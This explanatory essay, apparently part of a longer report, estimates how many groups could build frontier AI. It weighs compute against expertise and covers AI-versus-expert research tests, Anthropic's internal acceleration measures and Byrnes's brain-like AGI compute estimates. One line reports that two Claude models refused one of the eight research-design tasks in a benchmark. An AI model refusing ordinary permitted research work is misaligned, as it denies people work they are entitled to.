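Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, give a rough measure of how far followers trail the frontier. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that their lag had stayed fairly constant. The best open-weight models are now Chinese and are still some months behind.

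Followers have stayed a steady number of months behind, which suggests that they keep learning what they need. If a few laboratories had kept the essential knowledge to themselves, we would expect the lag to grow as their secrets accumulated. But some of this steadiness comes from distillation, which passes on results without all the knowledge behind them. Compute may also become a greater obstacle. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening, and Epoch AI expects American companies' new data centres to give them a larger advantage in the near term.

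The lag also doesn't show whether the followers are short of compute or skill, because most have less of both. Companies with plenty of compute are a better test, and several are evidence against the idea that compute and intent are enough. Epoch AI points out that the best models aren't always the ones trained with the most compute, and describes Grok 3 and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, as probably inefficient for their size. Amazon had money, chips and an experienced leader, but was still struggling to keep up in early 2026. Meta was determined to compete and credited about 560 people on Llama 3, but a year later it was starting again with a new team and offering its rivals' researchers enormous sums to join.

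These three companies may have been short of people with good judgement, or they may have organised capable people badly. Either way, a few hundred good engineers and a large data centre didn't guarantee a leading model. All three still produced models far beyond what a university could have trained, so the missing skill seems to have kept them from leading but not from competing.

I think the argument about compute and intent is therefore mostly right about followers but too simple about leaders. It also understates how much know-how depends on compute, because people learn which ideas fail at scale by running experiments at scale, and until recently only a few companies could pay for those. DeepSeek built V3 less than two years after its founding, with a team that had mostly never worked at a leading laboratory. If many more groups had its compute, the contributor tier could grow considerably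 in a similar time, and some of those contributors would become leads.

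## Tests of whether AI systems can replace expert researchers

A group without experienced staff might also get some of the skill it lacks from AI systems, in which case the number of skilled people would be a weaker guide to who can build a frontier model. In mid-2025 this did not seem close, because AI agents all failed the three-day trial that several consultancies passed. Models have improved a great deal since then, and researchers have now compared them directly with human experts.

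### A test of research taste

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures the part of research taste that involves designing experiments and interpreting the results. It has eight open-ended tasks based on frontier development, such as choosing pretraining data, fine-tuning a model and making one resist hostile prompts. The tasks are kept secret so that no model can learn the answers in training, but Jaffe and Sherburn published an example that they didn't use in the test. In it, the researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million to train a small model. The score is the average error across the languages, weighted equally. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu, so the researcher has to decide how much Chinese to discard and how often to repeat the Zulu.

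To separate taste from programming, Jaffe and Sherburn had the person or model being tested describe each experiment in words, without writing any code. A separate AI agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, then wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. The agent wasn't told whether its instructions came from a human. Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100 chip for 40 hours, spread over at most five days.

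The 24 human experts had recently worked at places like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each received pay for 4 to 16 hours of background reading before starting, and none could use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for the models:

compute multiplier = compute the best expert needed to reach a score ÷ compute the model needed to reach it

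A model's multiplier is 2 if it reached in 20 hours a score that took the expert 40 hours. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost an average of $282, including chip time, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The comparison favored the experts, because it compared each model's average over six attempts per task with the best result from about three people.

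The multiplier has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the models' final results relative to the experts' has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Recent progress has therefore mostly made models faster at reaching good results, and has done less to improve their final results.

### What eight tasks leave out

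Jaffe and Sherburn average a model's multipliers across the eight tasks using the geometric mean. A model that needed a tenth of the expert's compute on one task and nearly twice the expert's compute on another would average √(10 × 0.53), or 2.3. Because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier often varies between them by orders of magnitude, Opus 5.5 might have scored well above or below its result with a different set of tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn have more confidence in the trend than in any one model's score.

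TasteVal's tasks reasonably imitate work like the K2-Horizon team's trials of batch size. They don't test whether a system can decide which problems to work on, coordinate other people, or judge whether a small-scale result will hold in a much larger model, all of which someone directing a training effort must do. Training DeepSeek's R1 took more than 10,000 times as much compute as one H100 can provide in 40 hours, and much of a lead's value comes from knowing which ideas will fail somewhere between those two scales.

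Real research also rarely comes with a reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, and the lower figure understates the model's ability because the experts had known how the scoring worked. But the drop suggests that some of the models' success depends on having a clear target.

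The transcripts show that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, whereas the strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Mistaking luck for progress wastes a few hours on one chip, but a research lead who did so could waste a large part of a company's compute.

None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component missing from the literature, which a discovery such as a brain-like algorithm would presumably require. None of the experts' submissions contained one either. About 72% of them combined known methods, 20% followed an existing recipe and 8% modified one. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether people or models are better at invention.

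Models did worse at choosing between projects, a skill closer to what sets leads apart from contributors. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their answers with the views of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. The margin of error with 92 pairs is about ten points, so the model may have done little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement with experts isn't the same as being right, and Fable 5 is older than Opus 5.5.

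### Anthropic's own measures

Anthropic uses Claude to develop new versions of Claude. The company says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This percentage measures who wrote the code, and engineers still direct and review much of it.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer contributed eight times as much code per day as in 2024. A longer program isn't necessarily a better one, and Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

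In one incident, a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the machines with very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally take two to three days. The engineers who rescued the K2-Horizon run did similar work, so AI agents can now do at least some of the contributor tier's tasks.

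Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the main figure for research. The company had its own models rate how far AI was leading each piece of research and development work. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes leading as making the more consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take. Claude models may rate each other's work generously, but a constant bias would have affected both months, so the increase is probably more informative than the level.

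Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgement on real decisions. It found 129 moments in early 2026 when one of its researchers had taken a detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the company's best model from November 2025. Selecting moments when a person had gone wrong favours the model, so these results are good evidence that the models have improved, but not that Claude usually has better judgement than Anthropic's staff.

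In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best expected performance, using about $18,000 of compute, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the model that beat the TasteVal experts, describes it as "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". The card also reports that AI has not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development.

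METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an outside estimate six weeks later. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models. Its staff spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with AI assistance accounting for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

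The two assessments are closer than they sound. If the pace doubled and AI was responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level, just under the doubling that Anthropic said it had not seen. The details are hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

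### How labour, taste and compute combine

Eight times as much code could result in only twice the pace of progress if something other than coding is the limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code had become the constraint at Anthropic. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that if the rest of the job is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a limit. Suppose an engineer spends half her time coding and half on other work that every piece of code requires. If coding became instant, she could at most double her output. A much larger increase in code implies that the other work has also become faster, or that much of the additional code is less useful.

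Compute may be a bottleneck for research in the same way. Economists describe such limits with a production function, a formula for how much output a given set of inputs yields. A simple one for AI research is:

progress = [½ × labour^r + ½ × (taste × compute)^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Labour here means all the thinking and coding, whether people or AI agents do it. Taste multiplies compute because someone who chooses experiments well learns more from each hour of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn define taste the same way. The equal weights are arbitrary.

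The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. As σ approaches 0, only the scarcer input matters. When σ is 1, progress is the square root of the product of the two inputs, and at higher values each input can largely replace the other.

Suppose every input starts at 1, so progress is also 1, and AI agents then increase labour tenfold while the number of chips stays the same. In the last column, taste also rises to 2.3, Opus 5.5's score on TasteVal.

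| σ | Progress with 10 times the labour | Progress with 10 times the labour and 2.3 times the taste |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 5.6 |

If compute is a strict bottleneck, a laboratory gains nothing from extra labour, so the large volume of AI-written code matters least in this case. The laboratory has to choose its experiments better, which makes TasteVal most important here.

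One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, uses data from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If chips can do some of what researchers do, companies should have responded by buying far more compute per employee. They did, and the resulting estimate is 2.58.

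But models also grew, so an experiment close to the frontier needed more compute each year. Counting how many such experiments a company could run, instead of its raw compute, gives an estimate of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the margin of error easily includes zero. Depending on the measure, the same data imply that ten times the labour would make progress more than four times as fast or barely speed it up.

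Counting experiments seems the better approach, because if raw compute were the right measure, adjusting for model size shouldn't have changed the answer so much. Counting experiments would also fit Epoch AI's example of a laboratory that can run only ten large experiments at a time. But the data are poor, because the staff figures include people who do no research and the research compute is a guess based on one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The calculation also treats all workers as identical, though a brilliant researcher might save a lot of compute even if an additional ordinary one would not.

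TasteVal provides some evidence on that last point, because Jaffe and Sherburn could vary how long a model thought. Opus 5.0's multiplier rose as it used more tokens. Requiring the model to keep thinking while its experiments ran made it 1.38 times as efficient with compute as its usual maximum setting, but cost 53% more. The interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so that last step may not have helped, but the overall pattern suggests that careful thought can replace some experiments.

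According to Lorica, METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent development at Anthropic from speeding up further over the next year. That is evidence against a σ close to zero, but not very strong, because the company's chip supply was also growing.

### Smaller teams, and more people able to run one

AI assistance can reduce the number of experts a project needs. According to Anthropic, in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors a thousandfold, with one engineer overseeing it. The engineer estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years.

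A falling error count makes it easy to see that such fixes are working. The big decisions in a training effort rarely give such clear feedback, and a team may need weeks of compute to discover that one was wrong, so one person would probably have much more trouble directing AI agents through a whole effort. But many contributors to a frontier model write data pipelines, tests and infrastructure code, where mistakes tend to show up quickly, and those parts of the team could shrink a lot.

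The same assistance increases the number of people who could run a project. In the invented world of ten laboratories described earlier, each has six leads and 120 contributors. If agents did three-quarters of the contributors' work, each laboratory would need only 30 contributors. The existing 1,200 could then staff 40 laboratories, but the 60 leads would still be enough for only ten.

If AI also improves enough that a project needs only one lead, and a tenth of the other 18,800 people in the replicator tier can do a contributor's job with its help, there would be about 3,080 contributors, enough for roughly 100 projects, and enough leads for 60. Each project would employ about a quarter as many experts as before, but six times as many projects would be possible. The number of projects that went ahead would depend mostly on who could pay for chips, so the number of experts would hardly help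 to predict it.

So far, AI seems to be taking over the work of contributors faster than that of leads. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but the evidence that AI can choose research problems well is weaker and more mixed. For a while, leads may become relatively scarcer even as projects need fewer people overall.

### Who has the strongest models

More than a few laboratories can use Claude Opus 5.5, the model that beat the TasteVal experts. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) announced the release on September 22 of the model, which costs 40% less to run than Opus 5.

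Still, employees of the leading companies can use new models before anyone else. If the compute multiplier keeps doubling every three months, a company that has a model three months before its customers will have about twice their multiplier on tasks like these. A team using an open-weight model six months behind the best public model would have about a quarter of that model's multiplier.

Outside users also face restrictions. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused to do one of the eight TasteVal tasks. For its own tests, Anthropic has a version of Opus 5.5 with less safety training.

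People who get good advice about experiments also need the money to run them. At Jaffe and Sherburn's price of $2.50 an hour for each H100, 40 hours on one chip cost $100. Using 10,000 of them for a month would cost $18 million.

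## The argument that brain-like algorithms would widen the pool

Few groups could pay for a month on 10,000 H100s, however good the advice they get from AI. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AGI at the Astera Institute, expects a future kind of AI to need so little hardware that this obstacle disappears. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he predicts that once someone has developed the method, the actors able to train a superintelligence from scratch will "probably number in the tens of thousands", spread around the world. The method doesn't exist yet, so his estimate depends on several claims about the brain, computer chips and the course of research, and on some of them much more than others.

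### An algorithm nobody has found

Byrnes starts from the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. He thinks it is more or less a single learning algorithm that starts from random settings and learns everything from experience. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the human genome, and evolution changed them only a little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with that design invented farming, computers and rockets.

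If he is right, a fairly simple general learning algorithm exists, but nobody has managed to write it down. There are dozens of conflicting theories about what the six layers do. A program implementing a correct and complete theory could see, talk, reason and start companies, and existing simulations are far less capable than that.

Byrnes also thinks language models use the wrong kind of algorithm. He wouldn't call a system AGI unless it could, for example, found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue with no human help. He doesn't expect language models ever to do that, though he doesn't argue for this belief in the post.

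The size of the genome is a good reason to think that the brain's design is compact, but a much weaker reason to think that the design will be easy to work out or take little computing power to run.

### Training on a gaming computer

Byrnes guesses that training a human-level system from scratch would take about one consumer gaming GPU, the graphics chip in a computer built for video games. Most of his reasoning is in an earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023), which estimates how much computation a brain does:

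operations per second = synapses × signals per synapse per second × operations per signal

≈ 10¹⁴ × (0.1 to 1) × 1 = 10¹³ to 10¹⁴

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming GPU released in 2022, can do about 8.3 × 10¹³ operations per second, near the top of that range. Byrnes would be comfortable lowering the estimate by another factor of 100, because a program could run the brain's algorithm directly instead of imitating every neuron. A laptop can multiply two numbers almost instantly, but it would take far longer to simulate each transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same sum.

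In 2023 he gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming computer could run a human-level AGI at human speed. He assumed researchers would have had about three years to improve the method after it became widely known, so the estimate doesn't apply to the first working version.

Training an AI takes more computation than running it. A person needs about 20 years to become a competent engineer, so by analogy, training a brain-like AI should take about 20 times as much computation as running it for a year. For language models, one estimate puts the ratio at several hundred million. Byrnes admits he has no great explanation for the difference.

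In his 2025 post, Byrnes puts the training compute at a thousandth of what language models used in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the new method would need about 2 × 10²². At the speed given above, an RTX 4090 would take more than seven years. Byrnes says "many months", so he presumably expects a larger saving or a faster way of using the card. In a footnote, he says researchers would more likely use about ten H100s. At roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second each, ten H100s would need 23 days and cost about $14,000 at $2.50 per chip per hour, or perhaps twice that, since real training runs rarely get much more than half of a chip's rated speed.

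The AI researcher Jacob Cannell thinks that training would take about 1,000 GPUs, mainly because of memory. Byrnes had estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of information. He raised this to 100 gigabytes in 2024, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so 100 gigabytes wouldn't fit on one, but Byrnes kept his overall estimate. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* also pointed out that gaming GPUs reach full speed only when they multiply large, dense grids of numbers, but most of the brain's synapses are silent at any moment.

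The estimate of one gaming GPU therefore looks optimistic, even if Byrnes is right about the brain. Ten H100s could easily hold 100 gigabytes. But nobody has a working algorithm to measure, so Cannell's figure is about as credible.

### Thirty person-years or fewer

Byrnes expects that once a brain-like system first does something that looks clearly relevant to AGI, superintelligence will take between 0 and 30 more person-years of research and development, which a team of 15 could finish in two years. In *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast based on language models, the same stretch takes millions of person-years. Byrnes's estimate doesn't include the work before that first result. Researchers have already spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex, and he doesn't claim that the rest of that work will be easy.

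Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, more like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Byrnes thinks that most of the work is getting such a system to a human level of understanding, and that more training would then take it beyond that level. Its developers could also add neurons, speed it up and make copies. If they got stuck on a detail, they could consult about 100,000 neuroscience papers, which would then be easier to understand.

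Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet the field needed many years to get there. Programs for chess and go also took years to pass through the range of human ability. He estimates from AlphaZero's results that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman level takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. If ten H100s were enough for the human level, the superhuman system would need 300 to 3,000 of them for the same length of time.

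Another commenter argued that evolution works in small steps, each useful on its own, so the brain may combine something like 20 separate innovations. Researchers might find a few of them, build a mediocre AGI, and then take a long time to find the rest. Byrnes answered that a system missing a few essential parts would do nothing that language models can't already do, so nobody would be impressed until the work was almost finished. A third commenter compared this to copying a steam engine. Inventors improved the engine gradually, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may see nothing move until the last piece is in place.

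The steam engine analogy shows how both sides could be right about evolution and still disagree about how much research is needed. It doesn't make 30 person-years more likely than 3,000, and Byrnes himself presents the figure of 30 as a guess.

### Discoverers and copiers

The tens of thousands are people or groups who could train such a system once someone else had worked out how. Byrnes doesn't estimate how many people might make that discovery. He describes them as researchers who play with toy models and publish their papers and code openly. Some would presumably be neuroscientists.

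Copiers belong to the replicator tier. They would need instructions and chips, but they wouldn't have to understand the cortex any better than most users of a language model understand transformers. Byrnes points out that between 2018 and GPT-4, the field had to build huge data centres and train many experts in machine learning and parallel computing. A new method could use the existing people and chips, so it could widen the pool enormously even if only five people in the world could invent it.

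He doesn't explain how he arrived at tens of thousands, but a rough check is possible:

actors able to copy ≤ the smaller of (actors with enough chips, actors with enough skill)

If one gaming GPU were enough, chips would be no obstacle. Nvidia had reportedly sold about 130,000 RTX 4090s by early 2023, mostly to individuals. As for skill, Element AI counted 22,400 authors at leading AI conferences in 2018, and American wage records included about 34,000 published AI researchers around 2020. Many of these people could follow a good recipe, and there are more of them now, so tens of thousands of actors is a reasonable guess if one person can count as an actor. If copying took a team of five, there would be a fifth as many.

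The check also assumes that the recipe becomes public. If the discoverers kept it secret, nobody could copy it until it leaked or someone else found it. Byrnes also thinks the first superintelligence may appear before its developers have released anything, and may be able to overpower every competitor. In that case most of the tens of thousands would never get to use the recipe. The size of the pool matters more if the first system is less able to overpower competitors than he fears, or if an unfinished version becomes public early.

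### What the number depends on

The table shows how the result changes with the number of chips. It assumes that 20,000 actors have the skill and keeps the 23-day run and chip price used above. The numbers of actors with enough money are invented.

| H100s needed | Cost of one run | Actors with the money | Actors able to copy, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $14,000 | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | $1.4 million | 3,000 | 3,000 |
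| 100,000 | $140 million | 30 | 30 |

The size of the pool is limited by skill if training takes ten GPUs, but by money if it takes 1,000 or more. The prediction of a pool of tens of thousands therefore depends mainly on the claim about compute. A requirement of 1,000 GPUs would shrink the pool greatly but still leave far more actors than can train a frontier model now, though they would also need engineers who can keep that many GPUs running.

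The compute requirement might not stay that high. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Its central estimate for the next year is a 20-fold drop, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. At 20-fold a year, the requirement would fall from 1,000 chips to ten in about a year and a half, while at 2-fold it would take more than six years. These rates come from language models, and a brain-like method could improve faster or slower.

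Suppose instead that Byrnes is right about compute but wrong about research, and that the last stretch of research takes 5,000 person-years. A company with 1,000 researchers could finish in five years, while a team of 15 would need more than three centuries. A small group would then have almost no chance of finishing first, and people would probably see several weaker versions along the way.

How easily others could copy the result would depend on what the developers published. With complete code and instructions, a few people could repeat it, however long the original work had taken. If copiers had to repeat a tenth of the work, the share that Interconnects estimates for known methods, a project of 5,000 person-years would take them 500, which only large employers could manage. A project of 30 person-years, Byrnes's figure, would take three people a year.

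### Why nobody has found it yet

One objection is that AI companies have spent billions of dollars on research, so someone should already have found a method that is so much cheaper. Byrnes concedes that simple ideas with enormous profit potential rarely go unnoticed for long, but he gives wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was still unsolved in 2025 despite a $1 million prize. He suggests that it might simply be hard to prove, even if the proof turns out to be elegant.

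In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that neither people nor AI had yet made any progress on the Riemann Hypothesis. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). He released it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

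The example still supports Byrnes's narrow point, since an important problem stayed open for 167 years while many brilliant people wanted to solve it. It gives less support to his suggestion about elegance, because the first version of the proof had 17 million lines. But a 76,000-line version followed five days later, which Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Such proofs also always spell out steps that a mathematician would skip.

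The proof mainly strengthens a different objection, that AI systems will discover the new method themselves. In 2025 Byrnes expected language models to help with the search only in the way that Google or a programming library helps. That is hard to reconcile with Alpöge's account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), of guiding the approach until Claude overtook him near the end.

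But a computer can check every step of a proof, while an idea about the cortex needs experiments and may look useless until it is nearly complete. None of the AI submissions classified in TasteVal contained a component that was new to the literature. The evidence that AI could make this discovery is therefore still indirect.

Byrnes also said he wasn't sure it would matter to him, because he is concerned with the world after the discovery. It would make little difference to the number of copiers either. But the companies with the strongest models would be more likely to make the discovery first, and fewer people would need to understand the brain.

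### Whether language models will get there first

If language models reach superintelligence before anyone finds a brain-like method, the number of people who could use that method matters much less. Byrnes expected brain-like AI to take "probably 5 to 25 years" from 2025, which leaves language models plenty of time to get there first. He replied to this objection that language models would never reach superintelligence, whatever companies added to them, and that it would be clear quite soon whether he was right.

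By early 2026 Byrnes accepted that language models could do more than he would have guessed, but he still thought they would fail at work in which people spend months developing new concepts and building further concepts on top of them. Greenblatt put the chance that language models would be the main route to AGI at about 65%, assuming it arrives before 2035. Byrnes's position has become harder to defend since he wrote the post, because the Riemann proof was the kind of novel, difficult work that a sceptic might have expected language models to fail at.

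### Whether existing models already do what the cortex does

Some researchers doubt that the cortex has any secrets left to find. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* cited Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning and thinks existing models have already captured many of them. The commenter added that several alternatives to the transformer perform about as well but not much better. That could mean that learning algorithms have contributed all they can, and that any further gains will come from scale.

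People seem to learn from far fewer examples than machines. A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) argues that most such comparisons are unfair, because the teenager has already spent nearly two decades learning about objects, movement and other people. In one experiment it describes, people finished a simple video game in under two minutes, but needed more than 20 when the researchers disguised its objects. The paper concludes that most ways of closing the gap would take more compute than frontier systems use now.

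Byrnes replied in June 2026 that his low estimate comes mainly from how much computation the brain does, and only slightly from how few examples people need. He also said the comparison with the teenager need not be unfair, because no existing general-purpose algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. He doubts that the large amount of sensory data people receive explains human ability, because people born blind miss most of it and are just as intelligent. He listed several other differences between brains and language models, including the brain's ability to keep learning throughout life.

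In the same discussion, the essay's author agreed that a few algorithmic ideas were still missing but expected them to resemble existing ones. The author gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of a known algorithm, using over 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current hardware, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. If so, brain-like learning would be possible but far too expensive for most of the replicator tier.

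### Gains that depend on scale

The history of language models gives another reason to doubt that a small group could benefit first. An earlier analysis found that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested important innovations from that period in small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated that other innovations in the literature added less than another tenfold, so the two sets together explain less than 100-fold of the 22,000-fold gain. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary by the same group, attributes most of the total gain to innovations that help more as training compute increases.

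The transformer is the main example. Suppose its advantage over the older kind of network was ten times as large in large models as in small ones. A company that switched to it once and then only bought more chips would seem to have gained an extra tenfold from better algorithms, although the algorithm hadn't improved since the switch. If a brain-like method's advantage also grew with scale, it might be hard to see on ten chips, and the companies with the largest clusters would benefit first.

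Byrnes answered in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026). Apart from the transformer and a correction to how companies balanced model size against data, he thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm have made training perhaps ten times as efficient since 2018, or about 30% more efficient each year. He first guessed three to five times, but raised the figure after commenters listed techniques he had left out. He attributes much of the other progress to better data, as does *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025). Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer, since the term usually includes gains from data.

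As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, and he suggested how the difference might break down:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithm) × 2.5 (software tuned to the chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

On this rough split, seven years of work on the algorithm itself brought only a fivefold saving. Byrnes takes this as a sign that researchers quickly approach the best efficiency a given method allows, and don't have thousands of person-years of discoveries left to make. He expects them to approach that limit even faster with a brain-like method, because it wouldn't depend on training data and experiments would be cheap. In July 2026 he added a note to *Foom & Doom 1* making the same argument.

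He acknowledges that the analogy isn't strong evidence, and it doesn't show how hard it is to find a new method. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the importance of scale as weak evidence that past algorithmic progress is a poor guide to future progress. That would weaken both Byrnes's and his critics' arguments from this history.

Greenblatt's main objection is that someone with far more chips would automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. He expects an early brain-like system to be perhaps 1,000 times less efficient than the brain, so it would first work on a very large cluster, possibly in combination with a language model. This argument doesn't depend on the history of language models, and it fits Byrnes's main worry about his own compute estimate, which is that researchers will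 miss one of the brain's principles and make up for it with more compute.

Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100s, or the equivalent, would be first to take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks. This estimate covers only the first team to do it, not whether tens of thousands of others could do the same a few years later, once the method had become cheap.

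## How many neuroscientists could take part

The rough check on Byrnes's "tens of thousands" counted only people who already work on AI. A method taken from the brain might also attract neuroscientists. There are many of them, but few build learning algorithms, so the size of their field is a poor guide to how many people it would add.

### The size of the field

The largest neuroscience organisation is the Society for Neuroscience (SfN), with over 30,000 members in more than 95 countries. Its website still lists annual meeting attendance as above 30,000, but SfN counted 21,093 people at the 2025 meeting, including online viewers. Of those attendees, 27% came from outside the United States, so a large part of the field in other countries probably doesn't belong to the society. Its members also include physicians and many students, who made up 43% in 2025.

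Counting authors gives a far bigger number. *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (Fontaine, Gargiulo and colleagues, 2023) covers papers from 421 journals between 1970 and 2019 and identifies 886,074 authors, excluding anyone with fewer than three papers. Many have since retired, died or moved to other subjects. The number working today must lie between the two figures, but nobody seems to have determined it.

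Doctorates are easier to count in the United States. *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate*, a table from NCSES, the federal centre for science statistics, lists 1,238 in neurobiology and neuroscience for 2024 and another 107 in behavioural neuroscience under psychology, for a total of 1,345. It also lists 1,772 in computer science, 295 in AI and 220 in data mining and machine learning, so neuroscience produces nearly 60% as many new PhDs as those three fields together. Neuroscience also depends less on immigration. Temporary visa holders earned 18% of the doctorates in neurobiology and neuroscience, compared with 58% in computer science.

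The table has no line for computational neuroscience, which uses mathematics and computer models to study the brain. Its graduates are presumably counted under neuroscience, computational biology and computer science.

### People who already work in both fields

The main meeting for computational neuroscientists, COSYNE, draws over 1,000 researchers a year, or about one for every 30 members of the Society for Neuroscience. Some attendees are experimentalists who don't build models, and many modellers must miss it in any given year.

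Fontaine and colleagues also calculated what share of each of their 886,074 authors' papers were AI-related. They counted a paper as AI-related if its title or abstract contained a word from a fixed list.

| Share of the author's papers related to AI | Authors |
|---|---|
| None | 697,749 |
| Some, but less than half | 182,925 |
| Half or more, but not all | 4,977 |
| All | 423 |

About 21% had at least one AI-related paper, but only 5,400 people, or 0.6%, had made AI half or more of their work. The larger group includes anyone who once helped write a paper that used AI to sort brain scans. Fontaine (2025) found in *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* that AI in neuroscience has been strongly linked to research on neurodegenerative disease since the 1990s. Using a ready-made program to look for signs of Alzheimer's disease takes far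 less AI expertise than inventing a new learning algorithm.

The figure of 5,400 is more useful but also has problems. It covers five decades, so some of the people counted have stopped working. The 421 journals include *Neurocomputing*, which is also classed as a computer science journal, so a machine-learning researcher with no interest in the brain could be counted for publishing there. On the other hand, the data stop in 2019, when AI's share of neuroscience papers had just reached 10% and was still rising quickly.

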